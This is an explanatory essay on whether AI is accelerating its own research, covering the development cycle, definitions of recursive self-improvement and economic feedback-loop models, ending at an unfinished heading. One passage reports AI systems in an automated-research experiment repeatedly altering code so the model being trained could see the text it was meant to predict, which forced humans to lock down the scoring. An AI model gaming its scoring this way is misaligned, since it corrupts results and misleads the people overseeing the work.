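# How to tell whether AI is compounding the pace of AI research, and why policymakers need to know

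## How AI research is done, and how AI could speed it up

AI research, often called AI R&D, is the work of building better AI models. It includes science, such as deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and engineering, such as writing code and keeping the machines running. For most of the field's history, humans did all of this work. Now AI systems at the leading companies help build their successors by writing much of the code, running some of the experiments and grading some of the results.

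If better models speed up research, and faster research yields better models, each improvement could speed up the next. Whether this happens depends on which parts of the research AI helps with and what else the research needs.

### One development cycle

Most of these models are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer sets by working through huge amounts of text. A company makes a new one in roughly the following steps, though they overlap and many projects run at the same time.

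AI research starts when a researcher suspects that a change to a model's design, data or training procedure will give a better model for the same money. There are more such ideas than anyone can test, so a large part of the job is choosing among them, a skill researchers call taste. This stage mainly takes the time of experienced people. AI can help a little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and in some cases beat human experts. But according to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Claude still falls well short of the company's staff at choosing goals.

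Next, somebody has to turn the idea into code and assemble the data to test it on. AI seems to help a lot at this stage. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with staff of leading AI companies and outside experts, identifies engineering, especially coding, as one of the areas where AI adds the most value. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

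The team then runs a small experiment, training one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the change helps, the team tests it in larger trials, because what works on a small model may do nothing for a big one. Once the code runs, this stage mainly uses computing power rather than human time, although someone still has to spread the job across machines and watch for crashes. Anthropic reports that Claude now matches or beats skilled humans at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified.

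The changes that hold up go into the large training run, or pre-training, which takes the most data and a very large number of chips working together. Mistakes here are expensive, so engineers monitor the run and intervene using rules of thumb. Chan and colleagues think AI could help with the monitoring but note that there is little data on how well it does. In an anecdote from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

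The large run produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fix that with further training, called post-training. They first show the model examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. This requires many practice tasks with automatic scoring, known as environments. One company employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have built by himself. AI models also filter the training data and grade answers, jobs that used to need human judgement.

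Finally, the company evaluates the model on benchmarks and safety tests, and uses the results to help decide what to try next. Staff may already be working with the model by then, since Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using a new model before its public release. The next cycle therefore begins with a better assistant than the last, so an improvement in AI can lead to an improvement in AI research.

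Some researchers have run most of this cycle on a small scale without human involvement. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes ideas and an automated executor turns each one into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. One task was to find a better way to train a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that when the scores guided further ideas, the search found a training method within ten rounds that reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.0 per cent for the baseline.

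But humans had picked the problem, the baseline and the test. They also had to lock down the scoring, because during development the AI systems several times changed the code in a way that gave the model being trained access to the text it was meant to predict. Anthropic reports similar limits for an April 2026 project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

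### What the work uses up

The inputs to AI research are researchers, data and computing power, or "compute". Training compute is used for the run that produces a released model, experimental compute for everything the company tries along the way, and inference compute for running finished models, whether for customers or as research assistants.

AI companies spend only a small part of their research budgets on final training runs, though these get most of the public attention. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other companies.

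In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) could find no data on the inference compute that companies use for their own research. This gap matters because an AI research assistant uses inference compute for every hour it works, so the supply of chips limits how many assistants a company can run, however good they are. And an assistant that writes the code for an experiment in minutes still has to wait for the experiment to run.

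Better ideas reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency grew about two and a half times a year.

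Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles the first and triples the second has six times as much effective compute as before. (Usage varies. Toner and colleagues apply the phrase to the compute needed to reach a fixed training error, which is closer to a measure of algorithmic efficiency.)

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers find half a per cent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. When output *Y* depends on input *X* as *Y* = *X*^*a*, the elasticity is the exponent *a*. With *a* = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 41 per cent more improvements, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

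### Level, rate and change in the rate

How good AI is, how fast it is improving and whether that speed is rising are separate questions, but people arguing about AI progress often confuse them. For a car, the distance covered is a level, speed is a rate, and acceleration is a change in the rate. A car cruising at 100 kilometres an hour keeps getting further away without accelerating. If it speeds up to 130 and stays there, it will arrive sooner, but its speed is no longer rising after that one acceleration.

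People usually measure AI progress in multiples, so acceleration means that the yearly multiple is growing. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27. The yearly gains are 2, 6 and 18, so the curve steepens on an ordinary chart, but the rate of progress stays at threefold a year. If progress were accelerating, the sequence might be 1, 3, 12, 60, with the yearly multiple rising from three to four to five. A new model could break every record in either case, so broken records alone don't show that progress is accelerating.

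Telling which sequence the world is in requires a measure of AI capability, and two are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. A single score means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI built the scale so that a ten-point gap should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

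*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

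A steady pace therefore means a constant number of points gained per year on the ECI and a constant doubling time on the time horizon.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea that machines might take over improving machines is much older than these yardsticks. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in an article usually dated to 1965. Good (1966) imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought humanity would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

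Good wrote "unquestionably", but his argument depends on an assumption he did not prove. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument step by step and found that it rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence must always bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In other words, Good assumed that improvement does not get harder as fast as the designer gets better, which could well be false.

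Chalmers illustrates the failure with a series of shrinking gains. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than the one that built it, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. If each generation added 10 per cent instead, the twenty-fifth would be more than ten times as intelligent as the starting point.

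Even that second series is only steady growth if every generation takes equally long to build. For progress to accelerate, the gains must get bigger or the generations must come faster. Chalmers recounts an old argument that generations would come faster if computers designed computers. The first doubling of their speed would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He grants that the laws of physics would cut the process short.

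Experience in other fields gives some reason to doubt the premise. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research because ideas became harder to find. AI differs from these industries in that its product can itself do research. Chips come closer to this than crops do, because they help engineers design new chips.

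The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives another objection. The best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns how hardware affects intelligence, whereas Good's premise is about how intelligence affects design. The comparison also needs a unit of intelligence, and there is no agreed one. Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

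Good had in mind a machine superior to every human, but Chalmers notes that the loop could in principle start with any system able to design a better one. The argument could therefore apply to today's coding assistants and research agents, and this kind of loop is one of several things people now mean by "recursive self-improvement". Researchers could also try to measure the missing premise. But models would improve, and AI would write a growing share of code, whether each generation helped the next more or less than the previous one did. What observation would show that AI research is compounding, with each new generation of AI further speeding up the research that produces the next?

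## Speed-up, automation, feedback and self-sustaining acceleration

Whether AI is speeding up its own development depends on what people mean by it. Some mean that a programmer saves an hour, others that machine intelligence is about to grow without limit, and they often cite the same evidence. The claim has at least five meanings, and each needs its own definition.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

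The most modest claim is that AI assists AI research, meaning that researchers do at least some tasks sooner, more cheaply or better with AI than without it. This is hard to dispute now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Such assistance is enough to create a feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a system's outputs today returning as its inputs tomorrow. They add that most technologies arguably have such loops, and that AI has had them for a long time. So the argument is about how strong AI's loop is.

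A stronger claim is that AI raises the pace of research, meaning that capability improves faster than it would if the same people used the same chips without AI. Nobody can observe that alternative, so a chart of past progress can't establish the claim by itself. The pace might double because a company bought more chips. Or AI might double what researchers get done just as ideas become twice as hard to find, and the chart would then show no change in pace. Large gains on single tasks can also mislead. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only twice as fast.

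Compounding is a demanding version of this claim because each generation of AI has to add a further speed-up to the previous one's. Staff and chips may also grow, so a company's research could compound for years and then stop compounding when the company can no longer buy more chips.

Full automation means AI does all the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define a related idea, automatability, as the point at which AI, working alone, can improve technology at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it.

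A company could also automate too early. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary, quotes three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely keep a sector producing without any humans, so an AI company that removed all its staff at this point would be fully automated but slower than before. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people. Removing the people would raise productivity only at "supremacy".

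Other definitions already include a speed-up. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden define automated AI research as AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking per researcher before any feedback begins. If a forecast shows progress accelerating after "full automation", some of that acceleration may come from the speed-up in the definition.

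Full automation may not have a clear date either. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that it was unlikely to happen as one recognisable event, and that most of it would happen out of public view.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. If a company froze its staff and chips at today's level while its AI kept improving AI, progress would probably continue for a while whether or not the acceleration was self-sustaining. A rising rate of progress as the models got better would mean that it was, and a falling rate would mean that the process was fading. Acceleration that meets the definition now may still weaken later, leaving only what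 Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

The most extreme claim is that capability grows without bound in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this. Growth can accelerate forever without meeting that definition. Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then 4, then 3, with the *n*th doubling taking 12/*n* months. Growth keeps getting faster, but the sum of the doubling times has no limit, so capability is still finite on any date. In the old argument about computers designing computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite span. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, call the first pattern a "Type I" growth explosion and the second a "Type II" growth explosion.

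The Type II pattern comes from an equation that runs to infinity, and reality would depart from that equation at some point. David Roodman, whose model of economic history also runs to infinity, wrote that a real explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

Many writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean something large but finite. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, for example, describe a software intelligence explosion as several years of AI progress compressed into one. Davidson once defined the economic term "explosive growth" as gross world product rising by more than 30 per cent a year. Steady growth of 31 per cent would meet that definition without any acceleration.

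### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

People have used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for most of these claims. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it and may have coined it. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. AI companies today instead describe people and models working together within a firm to produce the next model.

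In a research note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, who also co-wrote the economics paper, sort the current uses of the phrase by how much feedback they require. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the yearly multiple itself rises. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, use it to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In June 2026 they wrote that "we are not there yet".

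So two people can look at the same company and agree on all the facts, yet one can hold that recursive self-improvement has been going on for years while the other finds none. Clark himself has used the phrase in two ways. In his newsletter, also in June 2026, he distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies shows a compounding speed-up. The maximalist version describes who does the work rather than how fast it goes.

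Usage in technical papers is even looser. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" are used for fundamentally different ambitions. Some of the systems only revise their own outputs, which need not change the underlying model, while others conduct AI research. Growth in the number of papers on "self-improving AI" is therefore weak evidence about the pace of the field.

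Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use the phrase as a technical term and instead asked how strong the feedback is. In November 2026, Ball distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He now works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself.

Ball uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railways. Ball regards this as the historical norm. He uses "strong recursion" for a technology that can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which as far as he knows has never happened. Even people don't qualify in his view, because each generation passes on knowledge to its children but does not design better brains for them. He reads METR's study of Anthropic as good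 evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion anywhere.

Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion suits his argument for laws that keep humans in control of AI development and against a ban on using AI to improve AI, but it is less useful for judging pace. Weak recursion covers everything from a modest coding aid to a rise in capabilities "more rapid than anything we have seen so far", which Ball thinks could come within about a year. A system capable of strong recursion, meanwhile, might develop its successor slowly. The distinction is the important one for people who fear that humans will lose control of AI companies, but those who fear that institutions will have too little time to react could have good reason to worry while recursion is still weak.

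### Where the claims come apart

The five claims are listed from least to most dramatic, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other.

An AI company with no human researchers could speed up or slow down, depending on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose its AI workforce can do twice as much research each time its algorithmic efficiency doubles, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the next three take 18, 27 and about 40 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the next three take 9, just under 7 and about 5 months, and progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's argument on the same grounds.

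Conversely, acceleration can sustain itself while people still do some of the work. The definition allows this, because it requires only that human labour stop growing. Suppose a fixed staff of a hundred chooses the research directions, and each new model carries out their plans so much better that the next model arrives sooner or improves by more. Anthropic describes a similar future, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, a conservative reading of its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person would steer far more work.

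I would not put so much weight on that argument.

If people must do 5 per cent of the work and AI makes the other 95 per cent instant, research goes 20 times as fast and then gets no faster. For the acceleration to continue, the human share has to keep shrinking or people have to get through it faster. Anthropic notes, for example, that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Research can therefore keep accelerating for a time while people still do some of the work, and how long that lasts depends on what is left for them to do.

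Progress can be very fast without any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Taking the lower figure for compute, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A company on that path would not be accelerating, because the multiple would stay at twelve. Anyone with enough money to keep buying chips could produce the compute part of that growth without a feedback loop. If their purchases grew by a larger multiple each year, they could also produce acceleration without one.

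Whether compute counts as an outside input depends on what the feedback loop includes. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute as an outside input, but in a fuller version of their model better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which improve AI again. An acceleration funded by reinvested revenue would therefore be self-sustaining only in the fuller model. They report that investors, rather than revenue, largely finance the companies' spending, so the simpler model seems closer to the facts for now.

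Ball similarly points out that even if a company's pace has risen for reasons other than training compute, its AI assistants run on inference compute, which every leading company has expanded enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth has to stop eventually, because a share can't exceed 100%, so the shift could raise the pace of research once without causing it to keep rising.

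Such a one-time rise is easy to mistake for the start of compounding. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, then 30 points a year after the staff adopt a new research agent, and the pace stays at 30. Progress accelerated during the change but not afterwards. The gain is still large, since three years at the new pace bring as much progress as six at the old one. But comparing one period before the change with one after it can't distinguish this company from one whose pace is about to double again. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks is such a comparison. Evidence of compounding would require at least a third period in which the pace rose again, and a reason to attribute that rise to AI.

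Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* distinguishes five questions about the period after full automation: how large the initial speed-up is, whether progress then accelerates, how suddenly the change comes, how high the growth rate eventually gets, and where progress levels off.

The initial speed-up could be large even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson credits this point to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and quantifies it. His calculation assumes that AI does all AI research and that compute keeps growing at a constant rate. The research workforce, which today grows through hiring, would then grow through additional chips and training that makes each AI researcher better, and the feedback loop would multiply the effect.

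To see how a weak loop can do this, call its strength *r* and suppose that new chips lead to a 1 per cent improvement in software. The better AI does more research and adds another *r* per cent. That improvement adds *r*² per cent, and so on. For *r* below 1 the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.5, the loop doubles the original improvement, and with *r* at 0.8, the improvement is five times as large. But each round of improvement is smaller than the last, so the process dies out unless more chips restart it. While compute grows steadily, progress is steady and faster than it would be without the loop, but it slows if compute stops growing.

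Davidson's quick best guesses imply software progress 3.3 times as fast as today's. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, because compute growth doesn't speed up. The result rests on guessed inputs and is very sensitive to *r* when *r* is close to 1. For example, raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplier from five to ten.

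Greenblatt's argument for expecting a large speed-up starts from a comparison of imaginary companies in AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. If an AI company with far slower researchers would make much less progress than an ordinary one, then a company with far faster researchers should make much more. In the comparison, the automated company has 50 years to work. One difficulty, which the post discusses, is that 50 years would leave time for a five-year training run, which fast-thinking researchers could not fit into an ordinary year. Speeding researchers up might also increase progress by less than slowing them down reduces it, since extra researchers are of little use once everyone is waiting for experiments to finish.

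Right after full automation, a weak feedback loop and a self-sustaining one could look the same from outside, because both would begin with a jump in the pace of research. Observers could distinguish them only by tracking the pace over the following periods alongside the growth in compute.

| Claim | What would show it | What people often mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists AI research | Researchers do some tasks sooner, more cheaply or better with AI than without it | A high score on a research benchmark, which doesn't show that researchers benefit from the model |
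| AI raises the pace of AI research | Capability improves faster than it would with the same staff and chips but no AI | More code per engineer, or a faster pace that came from buying compute |
| AI does all AI research | A company produces a new model without any human choosing the problems, doing the work or judging the results | A high share of AI-written code, or an autonomous project whose goal and scoring rules came from people |
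| The acceleration sustains itself | The rate of progress keeps rising while staff, compute and other outside inputs stay flat, or after analysts subtract the effect of their growth | Fast but steady progress, a single jump in pace, or full automation |
| Capability grows without bound in finite time | No finite record could prove it; the closest evidence would be doubling times that keep shrinking by a constant proportion | A steep exponential curve, or several years of progress within one year |

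## When a feedback loop sustains itself

Better AI can do more research, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. A feedback loop sustains itself when the first effect outweighs the second. Cunningham and colleagues turned this idea into a condition that researchers can check against data, starting from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

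### How past discoveries affect new ones

In the Jones model, people make discoveries and the discoveries accumulate. Applied to AI, what accumulates is algorithmic efficiency, *A*. The amount that researchers add to it each month depends on how much labour *L* they put in and on how high *A* already is:

new improvements = *L*^*q* × *A*^*s*

Both exponents are elasticities. The exponent *q* measures how new discoveries respond to extra labour, and *s* measures how they respond to past discoveries. Old discoveries that serve as tools for making new ones raise *s*, and running out of easy ideas lowers it.

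Suppose a company's efficiency stands at 100 and its researchers add 10 in a month, a growth rate of 10 per cent. Later, the company has the same staff but an efficiency of 200. If *s* is 1, they now add 20 a month, which is still 10 per cent. If *s* is 0.5, they add about 14, which is more than before but only 7 per cent, so progress has slowed. If *s* is 1.2, they add about 23, or 11.5 per cent, so progress has sped up.

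Growth therefore accelerates by itself only if *s* is above 1. In traditional industries such as agriculture, economists have found values well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, that also found values below 1 for software and AI algorithms when this is the only loop. If people did all the research, progress in efficiency would slow once companies stopped expanding their effort.

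### Adding AI to the loop

AI gives past improvements a second way to lead to new ones. With higher efficiency, the same training compute produces a more capable model. That model adds to the research effort, and more effort produces more improvements. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity.

Each step has its own elasticity. Let *c* be the response of capability to efficiency and *u* the response of research effort to capability, and let *q* now be the response of new improvements to research effort as a whole. Percentage effects multiply along a path, so one per cent more efficiency leads to *q* × *u* × *c* per cent more improvements by way of better AI. It also changes the flow of improvements by *s* per cent directly. Adding the two paths gives what Cunningham and colleagues call the total elasticity:

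total elasticity = *s* + *q* × *u* × *c*

The acceleration sustains itself if this total exceeds 1 while staff, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The reason is the same as in the example above, where improvements had to grow faster than efficiency. If *s* is 0.5, the path through better AI must contribute more than 0.5. If it contributes only 0.3, the total is 0.8 and progress fades.

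The rule is hard to apply in this form because it requires separate values for *s* and *q*. Cunningham and colleagues get round this by subtracting *s* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *s*, which is positive as long as past discoveries don't sustain the acceleration without AI's help:

*q*/(1 − *s*) × *u* × *c* > 1

The first term is the return to research. It measures how many per cent higher efficiency eventually ends up if research effort runs one per cent higher throughout. Historical growth rates are enough to estimate it. Growing effort pushes the growth rate of efficiency up, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas drags it down. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two must cancel, and then

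return to research = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Growth rates in this formula are logarithmic, so doubling each year counts as ln 2 and quadrupling as ln 4, which is twice as much. If efficiency doubled every year while effort quadrupled, the return to research would be 0.5.

The product of the three terms is the loop strength, the same *r* as in the series 1 + *r* + *r*² + … for a gain that passes round the loop again and again. Loop strength and total elasticity cross 1 together, but they are different numbers:

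total elasticity − 1 = (1 − *s*) × (*r* − 1)

For example, a loop strength of 0.6 means a total elasticity of 0.8 if *s* is 0.5, but 0.6 if *s* is 0. Anyone comparing two published estimates has to check whether each one is a loop strength or a total elasticity.

### Why the early doublings reveal so little

Suppose efficiency is tripling every year, so that it doubles every 7.6 months, and a company then freezes its staff, its chips and all other outside inputs. If the total elasticity stays constant at *E*, every doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*E* − 1). After *n* doublings, the doubling time at the current rate is

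7.6 months × 2^(*n*(1 − *E*)).

| Total elasticity | Time the first doubling takes | Doubling time after one doubling | Doubling time after five doublings | Time all five doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.1 months | 8.7 months | 15.1 months | 4.6 years |
| 1.0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.2 | 7.1 months | 6.6 months | 3.8 months | 2.3 years |

The first doubling takes only about a month longer when the process is fading than when it is sustaining itself. Nobody could detect that difference today, since published estimates of annual efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. After five doublings, the difference is obvious because the fading process is a quarter as fast as the self-sustaining one. But by then more than two years have passed even in the fastest case, and efficiency has risen 32-fold. Observers who want an earlier answer have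 to estimate the elasticities.

If the total elasticity stayed at 1.2, the equation would reach infinity after about 4.6 years. Any constant value above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, so a self-sustaining acceleration does too unless the elasticity falls. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues in its abstract that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that they neglect a class of growth that is faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. It also highlights the "generation time", the time needed to go once round the loop.

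The equation behind the table has no generation time, so every improvement helps researchers immediately. In reality, a company must first train, test and deploy the improved model. If that always takes at least a month, say, today's research can't benefit from improvements less than a month old. Capability then stays finite on every date, even if it grows faster and faster.

### Putting numbers into the rule

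Cunningham and colleagues estimated two of the three terms and calculated how large the third would have to be. To estimate the return to research, they used a figure of threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. They assumed that research effort also triples each year, because estimates put yearly growth at two- to threefold for staff at leading AI companies and about 3.3-fold for the total stock of AI chips. Equal growth rates give a return to research of 1.

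To estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, they measured capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that each ECI point multiplies capability by the same factor. On this scale, a regression of ECI scores on training compute gives a response of about 6.5, which means that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points.

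With these two values, the loop strength is 1 × *u* × 6.5, which passes 1 when *u* exceeds about 0.15. So each additional ECI point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

No study measures this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from about a year and a half of progress. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from that time did not show conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that they got about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and 0.09 × 6.5 gives a loop strength of nearly 0.6.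 The gain over those 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

Whitfill and Cunningham conclude in a research note for METR that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration at present. But they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and the inputs support that description.

The return to research depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which analysts have to infer from incomplete data on training compute. The table shows how the return varies with the estimate of efficiency growth, assuming research effort triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues collected all the growth figures, some of which cover only pretraining, while others cover everything that goes into a model.

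| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed to reach the threshold | Loop strength at 9 per cent per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42 per cent | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18 per cent | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15 per cent | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold (everything) | 1.1 | 13 per cent | 0.7 |
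| 10-fold (everything) | 2.1 | 7 per cent | 1.2 |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI published the highest estimate in February 2026. If it is right, the loop is already sustaining itself. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Companies now run far more AI for their own research than they did a year ago, and if total effort has been growing faster than threefold, the return to research is lower than the table shows.

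The figure of 6.5 comes from a regression across many models, which may make it look firmer, but it assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in training compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If they are right, equal gains in efficiency and compute may not be worth the same, and the regression measures only the effect of training compute.

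The 9 per cent is the least reliable number. It comes from researchers' own impressions, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. Anthropic published the fourfold figure with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points may describe different systems. A researcher who gets four times as much done also doesn't quadruple the research effort, because experiments need chips as well as labour. Salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model, by one estimate. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per ECI point, which makes the loop strength about 0.2.

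An error in the other direction is also possible, because 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, while the condition depends on how much the latest point adds. Suppose uplift had reached only 1.2-fold by the halfway mark and then rose to fourfold. The first eight points would have added about 2 per cent each and the last eight about 15 per cent each, so the loop would be at the threshold by the end.

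Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is happening, though perhaps less dramatically. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

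Newer evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's November 2026 study attributes about 80 per cent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to the company's use of its own AI. But a loop strength of 0.5 can double the pace of progress in efficiency while outside inputs keep growing, so a loop above or below the threshold could have caused the doubling.

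### A second way to estimate the missing term

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that uses company spending instead of asking researchers how productive they feel. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. For example, if ten per cent of the budget goes on running AI researchers, one per cent more AI researchers should raise research effort by 0.1 per cent.

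A more capable model also makes each AI researcher more productive. Estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The response of research effort to capability, *u*, is that percentage multiplied by the share of spending that goes on running AI researchers.

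With a return to research of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the loop strength is roughly one to two times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. A company that spent a tenth of its budget this way would have a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. To reach 0.6, it would have to spend about 30 to 60 per cent. Spending about half the budget would take the loop to the threshold at the higher value of an ECI point, but at the lower value even the whole budget would fall just short.

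No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If they are right, this method gives a weaker loop than the 0.6 in their main calibration. I don't have much confidence in either figure. The estimates of what a point is worth combine two older studies of different tasks. The method also assumes that companies have already found the right balance of inputs, but OpenAI raised its internal coding inference 100-fold in six months and has probably not finished adjusting. Its AI researchers may therefore be worth much more than it has been paying for them.

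### Burtsev's reproduction number

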